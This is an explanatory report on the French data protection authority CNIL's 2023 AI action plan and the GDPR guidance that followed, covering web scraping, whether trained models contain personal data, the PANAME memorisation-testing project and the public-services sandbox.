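# The CNIL's May 2023 action plan on artificial intelligence

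## What the CNIL promised in May 2023, and why

On 16 May 2023 the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, published an action plan on artificial intelligence. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, had been available for less than six months, and people in France had already complained to the CNIL about it. The plan, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), lists what the authority would study, publish, support and inspect. Much of the list continued older work on video surveillance and training data. The work on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on a user's instruction, was new.

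France created the CNIL by a law of 6 January 1978 as an authority independent of the government. It advises companies and public bodies, gives opinions on draft laws and decrees (the government must request some of these), handles complaints from individuals and carries out inspections. Its inspectors can visit premises, demand documents, hold hearings or examine a service online. The CNIL can then order an organisation to correct a breach, and can fine it. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports 303 staff, a budget of €30.2 million, and 20,150 complaints received and 323 inspections carried out during the year.

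### Why a chatbot concerns a data protection authority

The main law the CNIL applies is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a name on a public web page. Anyone who collects or uses such data needs one of the legal bases the GDPR accepts. The best known is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent, but the interest must be lawful, the data must be necessary for it, and it must be balanced against people's rights. People also have the right to access their data and to have it corrected or erased, and in many cases to object to its use.

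These rules affect a chatbot at three points. First, its developer trains a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from web scraping, the automated collection of data from public web pages. *IA génératives* (Vallet, 2023), a set of slides by the head of the CNIL's AI department, puts the training data at about 570 gigabytes, from sites including those of Reddit, the European Parliament and *Le Figaro*. Most people who appear on such pages have never dealt with OpenAI. Second, users' conversations may contain anything from medical worries to an employer's documents, and the company may reuse them for training. Third, the chatbot's answers can include false statements about a real person. They can also reveal true, private information through memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training data that can appear in its answers or that an attacker can extract.

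The answers are the hardest of the three to bring under the GDPR. Denis (2023), the CNIL's president, told members of parliament in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale* that correcting errors inside a trained model was technically impossible, because it would require a complete retraining. (GPT-3, from the family of models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns.) Denis suggested add-on modules that correct errors in the model's output. In June 2023, Vallet still listed it as an open question whether a false answer about someone breaches the GDPR at all.

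### From the 2017 report to the first complaints

The CNIL was working on AI before ChatGPT appeared. In 2017 it organised a public debate on algorithms, which led to a report on their ethics and on how humans can keep the upper hand. On 5 April 2022 it put a set of AI resources online, including explanatory fact sheets and the *Self-assessment guide for artificial intelligence (AI) systems*. The guide has seven sheets, which take an organisation from choosing a clear objective to completing the compliance paperwork. That July, after a public consultation, the CNIL published a position on augmented cameras, which are video cameras with software that analyses their images automatically. The summary *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces* mentions detecting objects and suspicious events among their uses.

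In August 2022 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, recommended that the CNIL become the national supervisor for AI under the future European rules, with more resources. The CNIL (2023) cited this advice on 26 January 2023 when it announced an AI department of five lawyers and engineers. Its job was to build the CNIL's expertise, prepare for the European regulation, develop contacts with researchers and companies, and help colleagues with complaints. The department had six people according to the annual report for 2025, in which Denis wrote that it would have to grow.

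On the same January day, the CNIL started work on databases for training AI and promised first recommendations "in the coming weeks". It left trained models for a separate project later. Its examples of AI in daily life were voice assistants, sorting job applications and fighting tax fraud. They did not yet include a widely used chatbot, although by Denis's figures ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok. An Odoxa poll found that one in five French people had used ChatGPT.

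Italy forced the issue. On 20 March 2023 a data breach at ChatGPT came to light, affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, the Italian counterpart of the CNIL, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out its four findings:

- OpenAI did not inform people about the use of their data.
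- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes wrong.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over.

Legally, the Garante temporarily limited the processing of data about people in Italy while it investigated, though the press described this as a ban. OpenAI responded by blocking access from the country.

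The Garante could act alone because, according to Vallet's slides, the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply to ChatGPT at that time. The one-stop shop assigns a cross-border case to a lead authority, that of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Without it, each national authority was free to open its own case.

French complaints followed within days. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023) described the first two. Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International had tried to open an account and was not asked to consent to terms of use or a privacy policy. David Libeau, a developer, had found personal information about himself in ChatGPT. By 13 April there were five complaints, including one from the member of parliament Eric Bothorel, and the CNIL opened a procedure to examine them (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). At the same time,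 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, created a task force on ChatGPT.

### The plan, pillar by pillar

The CNIL grouped its commitments under four aims: to understand AI systems, to guide their development, to support innovators, and to audit and control. It also said the work would prepare for the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in May 2023 and became law in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *French CNIL released an action plan for AI* says the plan came out a few days after the European Parliament adopted a compromise position on that draft, and interprets the new department as a sign that the CNIL wanted to take charge of AI matters.

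Under the heading of understanding, the CNIL named six questions as a priority for the AI department and for LINC, its digital innovation laboratory:

- the fairness and transparency of the data processing behind AI tools;
- the protection of publicly available web data against scraping;
- the protection of what users type in, from its collection to its possible reuse for training;
- people's rights over data used in training and over data that appear in a system's output;
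- protection against bias and discrimination;
- the new security problems of these tools.

The CNIL set no deadline for any of the six and did not say what form the answers would take. The only product it mentioned here was a LINC dossier on how generative AI works and on its legal and ethical problems. That dossier already existed, because LINC dates the dossier's articles to 26 April.

The guidance pillar was far more definite. Companies had told the CNIL that they did not know how the GDPR applied to AI, above all to the training of generative systems, and the CNIL (2024) later described the plan as the start of an effort to give them legal certainty. It promised two things. One was a guide on the sharing and reuse of data, including data freely accessible on the internet, which it would "soon" put out to consultation. The other was a series of publications on the design of AI systems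 and training databases, starting in the summer of 2023. (These became its how-to sheets.) The CNIL named the topics in advance:

- when a developer can rely on the GDPR's special rules for scientific research;
- how to apply the rule that data must serve a defined purpose to a general-purpose model, whose later uses nobody knows in full;
- who is responsible for what among those who build a database, those who train a model on it and those who use the model;
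- how to select training data so that they are accurate and no more than necessary;
- how people can exercise their rights of access, correction and objection;
- how long a developer may keep the data.

This part of the plan is the easiest to check because it lists subjects and gives a starting date. That date was already later than the "coming weeks" announced in January. In September 2023 Denis told the National Assembly that the CNIL also aimed to publish its doctrine on generative AI before the end of the year. The pillar ends with less specific plans for "ethical reflections" on the sharing of models, bias and the certification of AI systems.

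For innovators, the CNIL mostly listed programmes it already ran. Its sandbox gives selected projects tailored legal and technical advice without exempting them from the law. It had taken 12 health projects in 2021 and 10 education projects in 2022, and the CNIL now committed to a call for projects for 2023, with AI in the public sector as a theme. A second programme helped suppliers of augmented cameras for the experiment that French law allowed around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A third, "enhanced support", helped innovative companies comply with the GDPR, and its first participants were AI firms. The CNIL also wanted a "sustained dialogue" with research teams and companies, and gave an e-mail address for contacting it.

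The pillar on audit and control mixes the vaguest of the important commitments with some of the firmest. The CNIL called it "essential" to develop a tool for auditing AI systems, both before and after they go into use, but named no date and did not describe the tool. For inspections it fixed three priorities for 2023:

- whether public and private bodies were following its 2022 position on augmented cameras;
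- the use of AI against fraud, for instance social insurance fraud;
- the complaints it had received, including several against OpenAI, on which it confirmed that a procedure was open.

The CNIL would check in particular whether organisations had made a written assessment of the risks to people's data, informed the people concerned and given them workable ways to exercise their rights. It had already announced part of the camera priority in a notice of 21 March 2023 on its *Artificial intelligence* page, which planned inspections only of public bodies' smart cameras.

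Read strictly, the plan made few firm promises: publications from the summer, a call for the 2023 edition of the sandbox, and inspections on three subjects within the year. The data-sharing guide and the audit tool were definite products but had no real deadline. Even the firm promises only committed the CNIL to carrying out work. It undertook to investigate the complaints against OpenAI, for example, but set no date for a decision.

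### Guidance in France, an order in Italy

The plan made no new law and banned nothing. It could not change the GDPR, which already applied to every system the plan discussed, and the recommendations it announced would be what the CNIL calls "soft law", an authority's account of how it reads the rules. The CNIL could have issued an urgent order, as the Garante had done six weeks before. The plan does not explain why the CNIL didn't, so the reasons have to come from what officials said at the time.

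Denis told the National Assembly that nobody can regulate well what they do not understand. The AI Act would not apply until 2025 at the earliest, and companies needed answers in the meantime. Vallet explained in Polytechnique Insights' *Is it possible to regulate AI?* (2023) that the GDPR is technologically neutral and does not prescribe how to handle personal data in AI, so the authority first has to adapt the regulation's general principles. The CNIL also stated openly in the plan that it wanted French and European AI companies to emerge and prosper within the rules. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also opposed blocking ChatGPT, although Techzine's *French Digital Minister* pointed out that the decision belonged to the CNIL. Helen Dixon, the Irish regulator, had warned in Computing's *Ireland's DPC against banning chatbots* against "rushing into prohibitions that really aren't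 going to stand up".

The Garante saw the matter as urgent because, if a company is processing a whole population's data without notice or a legal basis, the breach continues every day that the authority spends developing doctrine. It also had leverage, since OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April as a condition of lifting the limitation. OpenAI had to publish a notice on its training data, let users and non-users object to the processing of their data, offer correction or, where that was impossible, erasure, and add an age gate. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April.

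Four weeks is fast, which weakens the French premise a little. Telling people what happens to their data and asking their age did not depend on any new doctrine about language models, but settling the legal basis did. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop relying on contract and to choose between consent and legitimate interest, but only for the data of ChatGPT's users. For text scraped from the web, it required OpenAI to inform people and give them a way to object, but did not settle which legal basis, if any, could justify the collection. The CNIL proposed to work on that question in its guide on freely accessible data.

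According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI made the additional information it had prepared for the Garante available to users and non-users across Europe, including in France, more than two weeks before the CNIL published its plan.

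## The guidance on training AI with personal data

The Garante had left open which legal basis, if any, can justify scraping people's data to train a model. The CNIL gave its final answer in June 2025, two years after the action plan. It published its recommendations in four batches and dealt with less contested subjects earlier.

The CNIL published the first drafts in October 2023, slightly later than the summer start promised in the plan. The CNIL (2024) received 43 contributions in a two-month consultation, 29 of them from for-profit organisations, and published the first final sheets on 8 April 2024. On 10 June it opened a second consultation, on seven more drafts and a questionnaire about applying the GDPR to models, which drew 62 contributions by 1 October. The sheets on informing people and on their rights became final on 7 February 2025, those on legitimate interest and web scraping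 in June, and those on annotation (the labelling of training data), security and the status of models on 22 July. The series then had 13 numbered sheets, plus an introduction and a supplement on scraping. The CNIL (2025) also issued a checklist for developers.

### The sheets against the promises

| Topic named in May 2023 | What the CNIL published | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for scientific research | Criteria for what counts as research, and a looser duty to define its purpose | April 2024 |
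| Purpose of a general-purpose model | A rule that the developer names the type of system and its feasible functions | April 2024 |
| Division of responsibilities | A sheet on roles, with further recommendations still to come | April 2024, in part |
| Selection of training data | Two sheets, on system design and on data collection | April 2024 |
| Retention | Rules on how long to keep training data | April 2024 |
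| People's rights | Sheets on notice and on rights | February 2025 |
| Sharing of models | A draft on open-source release, which the CNIL held back for rewriting | Draft of June 2024 |
| Bias | Remarks in the sheets on legitimate interest and annotation | June and July 2025 |
| Certification | No sheet | – |

The CNIL therefore covered all six design topics at least in part, most of them within a year. Denis had hoped to publish the doctrine on generative AI by the end of 2023, but it came much later because the sheets on legitimate interest and scraping, which matter most to chatbot developers, took 18 months longer. The CNIL also issued the data-sharing guide, with a draft in summer 2023 (CNIL, 2023) and then recommendations for those who reuse data published on the internet (CNIL, 2024).

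The 2024 sheet explains who is responsible for a dataset or a training run, but not what duties a company has when it builds on someone else's model and that model contains personal data. In July 2025 the CNIL (2025) announced that recommendations on this would follow in the second half of the year. They were also to cover open-source release and to go through a public consultation. They do not appear to have been published. The January 2026 English version of the sheet on model status described them as "upcoming", and that wording was still online in July 2026.

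### A worked example: scraping forum posts

Suppose a French company wants to sell a chatbot that answers questions in everyday French, and plans to train its model on posts from public discussion forums going back to 2010. Most forum users post under a pseudonym and some under their real name, and they write about their cars, their children and their illnesses. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), which summarises all the sheets, sets out what the company has to do.

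The company chooses the posts for its own model, so it is the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. It has to state a purpose, and the CNIL considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too vague. The company doesn't have to foresee every use, but can name the type of system, here a large language model, and what it will technically be able to do.

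Consent is impractical because the company has no contact with the authors. That leaves legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The EDPB (2024) set out the same three in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024 to align national authorities on AI models.

The interest must be lawful, clearly worded and real rather than speculative. The opinion gives the development of a conversational assistant as an example, and the CNIL accepts a commercial motive, so our company easily meets these conditions.

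The personal data must also be necessary. The company has to ask whether anonymised or synthetic text, or fewer forums, would work as well. The CNIL does not object to very large datasets, but it expects developers to select and clean the data and to prefer the technique that needs the least personal data. The company has little choice of technique for a language model, so the condition mainly affects which forums it scrapes and what it removes.

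The hard part is weighing the benefit of training against people's rights. A purely commercial benefit counts for less than one that society shares. The company must also consider that people lose control over what they wrote, and may censor themselves once they know that machines collect everything. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect when they posted. A post on an open forum is more public than one in a restricted group, and a forum that blocks scrapers gives its members reason to think that nobody will harvest their posts.

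For scraping, the CNIL makes some measures mandatory:

- The company decides in advance which categories of data it wants.
- It filters out the categories it doesn't need or, where no filter works, leaves out the kinds of site that contain them.
- It deletes irrelevant data as soon as it finds them.
- It stays away from sites that refuse scraping through a robots.txt file (a file that tells automated visitors where they may go) or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep robots out).

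Other safeguards are formally optional, but the company may need several of them to pass the balancing test. It can exclude health forums by default, collect only posts that anyone can read without an account, and replace user names with codes straight after collection.

Even if a company chooses its sources carefully, some of the text it scrapes will mention an illness, a religion or a political opinion. The GDPR forbids the use of such sensitive data unless an exception applies. The CNIL relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which applied the ban to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), which summarises the second consultation, extends this reasoning to a scraper whose settings do not target sensitive data and greatly limit the risk of collecting them. The company must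 still delete any such data once it learns of them, unless an exception lets it keep them.

#### Notice, objection and erasure

The GDPR normally requires the company to inform each author, but allows a general public notice where individual notice would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, gives an example of each case. A developer that collects 20 years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, may publish a notice on its website, but one that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and e-mail addresses, must write to them. Our company is close to the first case as long as it removes the real names.

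When there are many data sources, the CNIL allows the notice to list categories with a few main examples. The EDPB's draft instead asks for a list of sources that is as complete as possible, with reasons for any gaps. The CNIL also recommends leaving some time between the notice and the training, because people can do much less about their data after training.

A forum user who reads the notice can object, but the GDPR requires reasons relating to the person's own situation. The CNIL suggests that the company let people object without giving reasons, before it collects any data. The user may have to supply a pseudonym or a post so that the company can find the right data and remove it from the dataset.

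Denis had treated retraining as unworkable in 2023, but the final sheet makes it the default way to remove personal data from a trained model if the developer still has the training data. The developer may collect requests and retrain periodically, within three months at most. If it can show that retraining would be disproportionate, it may instead put filters around the model, provided they are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of names. Because large language models are expensive to train, filtering will probably be the norm for them.

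*CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that the information a chatbot reveals may come from a part of the system other than the model, such as a connected database. The user then has to address the request to whoever controls that part.

### Does the finished model fall under the GDPR?

People have these rights over the model only if the GDPR applies to it. Opinion 28/2024 asks authorities to decide this case by case. A model designed to produce information about the people in its training data always contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify those people from its parameters or extract their data by querying it. In the CNIL's view, most models trained on personal data will fail this test. The opinion also considers the consequences of training a model on unlawfully processed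 data, so mistakes at the scraping stage can cause problems later.

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the opinion. The company first looks for signs of memorisation. These include names and exact dates in the training data, people who stand out from the rest, and repetition, which is common in forums because users quote each other's posts. A model with many parameters relative to its data carries more risk, as does one trained without differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. The sheet gives the example of a large language model trained on huge, uncleaned internet datasets, and concludes that the developer must test it with attacks.

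The attacks start simple and get harder. The company might prompt the model with the first half of a post to see if it completes the rest, then try a membership inference attack, which aims to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If a quick test produces nothing, this proves little. If someone's telephone number comes out, the GDPR applies to the model. The company can then stop and assume that all its training data are equally easy to extract, or continue testing to find out which types really are. (The CNIL and its partners are developing software for such tests in a project called PANAME.)

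Using a chatbot may fall outside the GDPR even if the model behind it fails the test. This can happen if users can reach the model only through the chatbot, and the company limits access and filters the answers so that extracting personal data is sufficiently unlikely. The company must always prove this by testing attacks on the complete system. It could hardly do so after publishing the model for download, since anyone could then attack the model directly.

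A model judged anonymous can also lose that status later. If new techniques make it possible to extract personal data from it, the company may have to report a data breach to the CNIL within 72 hours. The company may avoid blame if its original analysis was sound and well documented, but in serious cases the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Too lenient or too heavy?

The CNIL's summary of the second consultation reports objections by type of contributor and does not name individual contributors. Civil society groups criticised the use of legitimate interest as the default legal basis. They argued that developers should ask for consent, and that the data of those who agree would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases and that strong safeguards can make legitimate interest valid. This is legally correct, but it does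 not address the claim that data from consenting users would be enough, which bears directly on whether processing other people's data is necessary.

Most contributors who discussed people's expectations thought that people could never expect scraping. Some argued that nobody who posted before ChatGPT's release in 2022 could have imagined this use. The CNIL responded with criteria and examples and kept its case-by-case approach. The objection is serious for our company because most of its posts date from before 2022. The criteria concern the kind of site and how public the post is, and neither helps much in judging what an author in 2010 could have foreseen.

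Critics also disputed the search-engine analogy. They said the Court of Justice had taken account of search engines' role in informing the public, which developers of AI models do not share. One civil society association added that developers cannot tell sensitive data from the rest, so they should not scrape on a large scale until they can. The CNIL kept its interpretation. The EDPB's 2026 draft partly supports it. Under the draft, the Court's judgment "can be relevant" to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, but only if the activity sufficiently resembles a search engine's. The developer must also filter before collection, delete afterwards, test the model and monitor its output.

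Developers had the opposite complaint. They doubted that effective filters exist, called immediate deletion disproportionate at this volume, and asked what would count as an "irrelevant" text for a general-purpose model. The CNIL kept both measures as a minimum and also required developers to respect robots.txt and CAPTCHAs. Several contributors argued that letting people object without giving reasons goes beyond the GDPR. The CNIL answered that the additional safeguards are not obligatory in themselves but may be necessary in some cases, so a cautious company has little freedom to skip them.

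The CNIL conceded other points to developers. It had suggested a voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI, but suspended the plan after many of the likely registrants opposed it. This decision most hurts people whose forum posts are scraped, because a notice on a company's website only helps those who know which company to look for. The CNIL also dropped its recommendation that developers collect only data people had "manifestly" made public, relaxing this to freely accessible data.

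That second concession may not last. The EDPB's draft gives an example of a text generator that generally passes the balancing test, but that generator uses only content that people have manifestly made public. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the draft acknowledges technical limits, such as the difficulty of making a model unlearn, without always adjusting its demands to them. This criticism applies less to the CNIL because it accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

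### From development to use

All the sheets cover only the period before a system goes into service. Contributors to the first consultation pointed out that development and use are not so clearly separated in practice, as the CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2024) acknowledges. The CNIL kept the division because the initial training of a model involves the most data. It published questions and answers on using generative AI in July 2024, and turned to particular sectors under its strategic plan for 2025–2028.

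The CNIL addressed schools first, in June 2025, with one set of answers for teachers and another for those legally responsible for the data, such as head teachers and ministries. In health, it worked with the Haute Autorité de santé, the body that assesses medical care in France, and the two consulted on a draft guide in March 2026. The final version, the CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins*, is for professionals and organisations that use AI in care, rather than its developers. By July 2025, the CNIL had also begun discussing a framework for the workplace with employers, unions and software makers. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists AI models, health data and security among the subjects of the CNIL's 2026 programme.

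AI agents make development and use even harder to separate. These programs, built on generative models, carry out tasks by themselves, such as reading a user's e-mail, calling other services and making payments. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), a note by the CNIL and CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, examines how agents affect the GDPR's principles. An agent with access to a whole mailbox may read far more than its task requires. It also keeps a memory between tasks, sometimes in several places, so a user who deletes a sensitive file can't be sure that its contents are gone from the agent's memory. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply when an agent alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

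The note proposes recording which data the agent used and which services it contacted for each task. It also suggests separate memories that expire, human approval for critical actions and an emergency stop. These are ideas for discussion, and the CNIL has not turned them into a how-to sheet. The note describes the existing recommendations as a first foundation and suggests that the EDPB write guidance specifically for agents. According to the note, joint guidelines from the EDPB and the European Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together were expected by the end of 2026.

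## Research on AI models and help for companies

In its how-to sheets, the CNIL tells developers to test their models for memorisation and to remove personal data on request. A small company may have no software for such tests and no way of knowing where copies of its model have gone. The CNIL's research has gradually moved towards these practical problems.

The CNIL started with general explanation, in LINC's dossier of April 2023. In summer 2024 it began research on explainability, the study of how to explain an AI system's predictions and decisions. According to the CNIL's *AI* (2025), the project combines mathematical analysis of the techniques with social science, and involves researchers from Sciences Po and CREST, a centre for economics and statistics. The first of three LINC articles, published on 8 July 2025, covers how the success of deep learning has renewed an old problem.

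The plan also raised the question of how to protect public web data against scraping. LINC completed a three-part series on this in June 2026. The series covers what websites can forbid in their terms of use and how they can block access. These measures are for website owners, so someone who posted on a forum in 2010 still depends on the forum to adopt them.

### Tracing a model's relatives

AI developers commonly download public datasets or models that others have trained, according to the CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024). Many of these models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters and anyone can modify them and release the result.

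Personal data is difficult to erase from an open model once others have built on it. Suppose an open model outputs a woman's telephone number, and its developer retrains it without the number. By then, one company has trained a copy further on its own data, and another has merged that copy with a different model. The developer's retraining doesn't change these two new models, which may still contain the number. She can't ask the companies to erase it until she knows that their models exist.

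Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, studied the genealogy of models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The AI department and LINC then built Genmod, an experimental tool that shows which models a given model came from and which were made from it. The CNIL's annual report for 2025 dates the first release to December 2025, but the CNIL's *AI* (2026) dates it to November. The version of 26 August 2026 added an English interface and weekly data updates. Searching all of a model's relatives takes about 20 seconds.

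Genmod only shows which models to check. A descendant may have lost the telephone number during further training, so someone has to test whether the model still contains it. The tool relies on public data from Hugging Face, so it can't show a copy that a company keeps on its own servers. It also doesn't determine who must act on the woman's request. The CNIL promised recommendations on these responsibilities for late 2025.

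### PANAME and tests of memorisation

The May 2023 plan promised an audit tool, but in an October 2024 presentation the CNIL (2024) still listed how to audit AI systems among its open questions. On 26 June 2025 it launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with three partners. They gave themselves 18 months to develop a software library, at least partly open source, that tests whether a model reveals its training data.

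The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) sets out each partner's role in the project. The CNIL steers the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, writes most of the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks. IPoP, a privacy project within a research programme led by Inria, the national institute for digital research, provides the scientific direction. Researchers have studied these attacks for about a decade, but they mostly wrote their code for scientific papers. Companies have to do a lot of work to adapt it, and there is no standard way to run the tests.

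The most basic test, the membership inference attack, exploits the fact that a model often responds with unusual confidence to something it has seen before. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try out the library, explains a version that uses "shadow models", which are stand-ins for the real model. In an audit, where the developer knows the right answers, it works roughly like this:

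1. The tester collects some records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not.
2. The tester trains several shadow models, including some records and leaving others out.
3. The tester compares how the shadow models respond to records they have and haven't seen, and trains another program, a classifier, to recognise the difference.
4. The classifier examines the real model's responses and guesses which records that model was trained on.
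5. The tester compares the guesses with the right answers.

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs the classifier on 1,000 forum posts from the training data and 1,000 that the model has never seen. The classifier flags 300 of the training posts and 50 of the others. It is right about 86% of the posts it flags (300 of 350), compared with 50% for random guessing, so the model is leaking information about its training data.

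How much this helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. If the same 1,000 training posts were mixed with 100,000 others, the same 5% error rate would produce 5,000 false alarms, and only about 6% of the flagged posts would come from the training data.

The classifier also missed 700 training posts, which a stronger attack might find. A correct guess shows that the model was trained on a post, but not that anyone can extract the text from the model. Knowing that someone's data was used in training can still be harmful. For example, if the model was trained on a register of psychiatric patients, it reveals that the person was a patient.

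Other attackers try to recover the content, which can be as simple as prompting a chatbot. With a face recognition model, an attacker can start from random grey pixels, check how likely the model rates them to show a certain man, and keep adjusting them to raise that score. The resulting image is often blurred but identifiable. An attacker who already knows someone's age, sex and postcode can also try different incomes to see which one produces the model's most confident response.

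Training shadow models may be the main practical obstacle. Several stand-ins for a large language model would cost far more to train than most companies could justify, and better software can't remove that cost. The CNIL seems aware of the problem, since it asks on its application form whether testers can supply shadow models and, if not, whether a lack of computing power is the reason.

The call opened on 26 February 2026 to companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU, which would take part without payment. The partners planned to hold a workshop on 13 April and publish the library in the autumn. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have released it, and there is no public sign that CNIL inspectors have used it. Even when finished, the library would be narrower than the tool described in the plan, which was meant to audit AI systems in general. PANAME tests whether models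 reveal training data, but not whether they discriminate or make mistakes.

### The sandbox for public services

On 28 July 2023, the CNIL invited applications for the sandbox it had promised, offering three places to projects on AI in public services. According to the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services “sandbox”* (2023), it received more than twenty applications, mostly from public bodies and mainly for generative AI, and chose four winners. It also offered legal and technical help to four other projects, including a chatbot for New Caledonia's administration and a tool for estimating athletes' chances of winning competitions, bringing the total in its announcement to eight.

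In April 2025 the CNIL published its advice to three of the four winners: France Travail, the public employment service; Nantes Métropole, the authority for the Nantes area; and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The fourth winner was Albert, an assistant for civil servants from DINUM, the government's digital directorate. The annual report also puts the number of supported projects at three and does not explain what happened to Albert.

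#### France Travail's training adviser

France Travail wanted to help its advisers choose from a catalogue of more than 20,000 training courses. Its tool uses Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral, installed on France Travail's own infrastructure. The model suggests courses based on the catalogue, the jobseeker's file and what the adviser types in.

The main legal problem was the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions with significant effects. The Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment of December 2023 interprets "decision" broadly. Applying that judgment, the CNIL's *Bac à sable « IA et services publics »* (2025) concludes that a suggested course could count as a decision.

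If France Travail's advisers always passed on the tool's first suggestion, the decision could count as fully automated even though a person had formally approved it. The CNIL therefore asked for clear suggestions that advisers can change, training in how the tool works and makes mistakes, and enough time and freedom to disagree with its suggestions. France Travail set up a training programme and appointed "AI correspondents" to link its branches with head office.

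The CNIL also found that the tool had no sufficiently significant effect on jobseekers, because they are always offered some course and the tool doesn't control access to jobs. The CNIL added that the link between a suggestion and a return to work is hard to measure. This point is weak, because an effect that is hard to measure may still be large. The safeguard for advisers also needs checking in practice, and the summary contains no figures on how often they reject the first suggestion.

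A second problem was that advisers could type anything, including a jobseeker's illness or family troubles. The CNIL suggested several solutions:

- Standard templates would protect people best, but would make the tool less flexible.
- Filters could block sensitive words.
- Alerts could warn advisers as they type.
- At the very least, France Travail should display a warning and train its staff to write prompts.

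The two teams also went through the jobseeker's file and identified data that the tool did not need and that could bias its suggestions.

The GDPR gives no general permission to use sensitive data for auditing an AI system, so France Travail could not use health data, for example, to check whether the tool treated ill people worse. The CNIL advised testing with data that are not sensitive but could still lead to discrimination, and noted that the AI Act might allow wider use of sensitive data in certain cases. It found no particular risk of discrimination in the planned use of the tool.

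#### Water bills and silhouettes

Nantes Métropole wanted to compare each household's water use with that of similar households and print advice on the bill. It needed data from other administrations, but tax secrecy was an obstacle. The CNIL helped identify a possible legal route, but Nantes had to continue with invented data. Its anonymisation methods worked on these data, though the CNIL warned that real records might be harder to anonymise because, for example, a family with unusually many children could stand out. The project was not yet in use in March 2025.

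RATP was testing time-of-flight sensors, which send out light and measure how long it takes to return. They produce silhouettes in which faces are generally unrecognisable. The original project was meant to avoid collecting personal data, but the CNIL concluded that most of the uses it examined would involve such data. Where ordinary security cameras cover the same place, the data are personal because RATP could match a silhouette with a face, even if it never does. The data are also personal if the purpose is to send someone to the person detected. The CNIL still considered the sensors less intrusive than cameras.

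### Support for companies

The enhanced support programme was already under way when the plan appeared. On 11 May 2023 the CNIL chose the website analytics company Contentsquare, Hugging Face, and the health technology company Lifen, and offered each several months of legal and technical advice. Genmod later used Hugging Face's data, but these are public, so their use doesn't show whether the advice changed the company's products. In December 2025 Denis told members of parliament about support for the postal group's digital subsidiary, Docaposte, and the lottery operator Française des Jeux, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025).

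The programme for suppliers of augmented cameras had a fixed deadline, the 2024 Olympics. Advice to suppliers could influence how they designed and trained their software, but not where a city or transport operator pointed the cameras. The CNIL had to oversee camera placement through inspections.

The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services* (2025) announced that the next sandbox would be for services for older people. It supported six projects. Its theme was a sector of the economy rather than AI, so the sandbox was more a continuation of the CNIL's support for innovators than of its AI programme.

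Most of the evidence that this work changed products comes from the 2025 sandbox summary. France Travail created a training programme for its advisers, and Nantes chose to let residents object to the use of their data even though it might have been able to refuse. These changes are real, but the projects are in development. The summary relies on what the project teams told the CNIL, and it does not compare the tools before and after the advice or report what happened to the people who used them.

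#### Advising and inspecting the same company

The CNIL's role as an adviser to companies can conflict with its power to inspect them later. A company may hide its problems from the advisers, and the CNIL may hesitate to punish a design it helped to shape. In the annual report, Denis presents guidance, support, inspections and sanctions as tasks that the CNIL already combined under the GDPR. Thomas Dautieu, who runs the CNIL's legal support, argues in the same report that it can keep up with AI only through constant dialogue with the people who build and use it.

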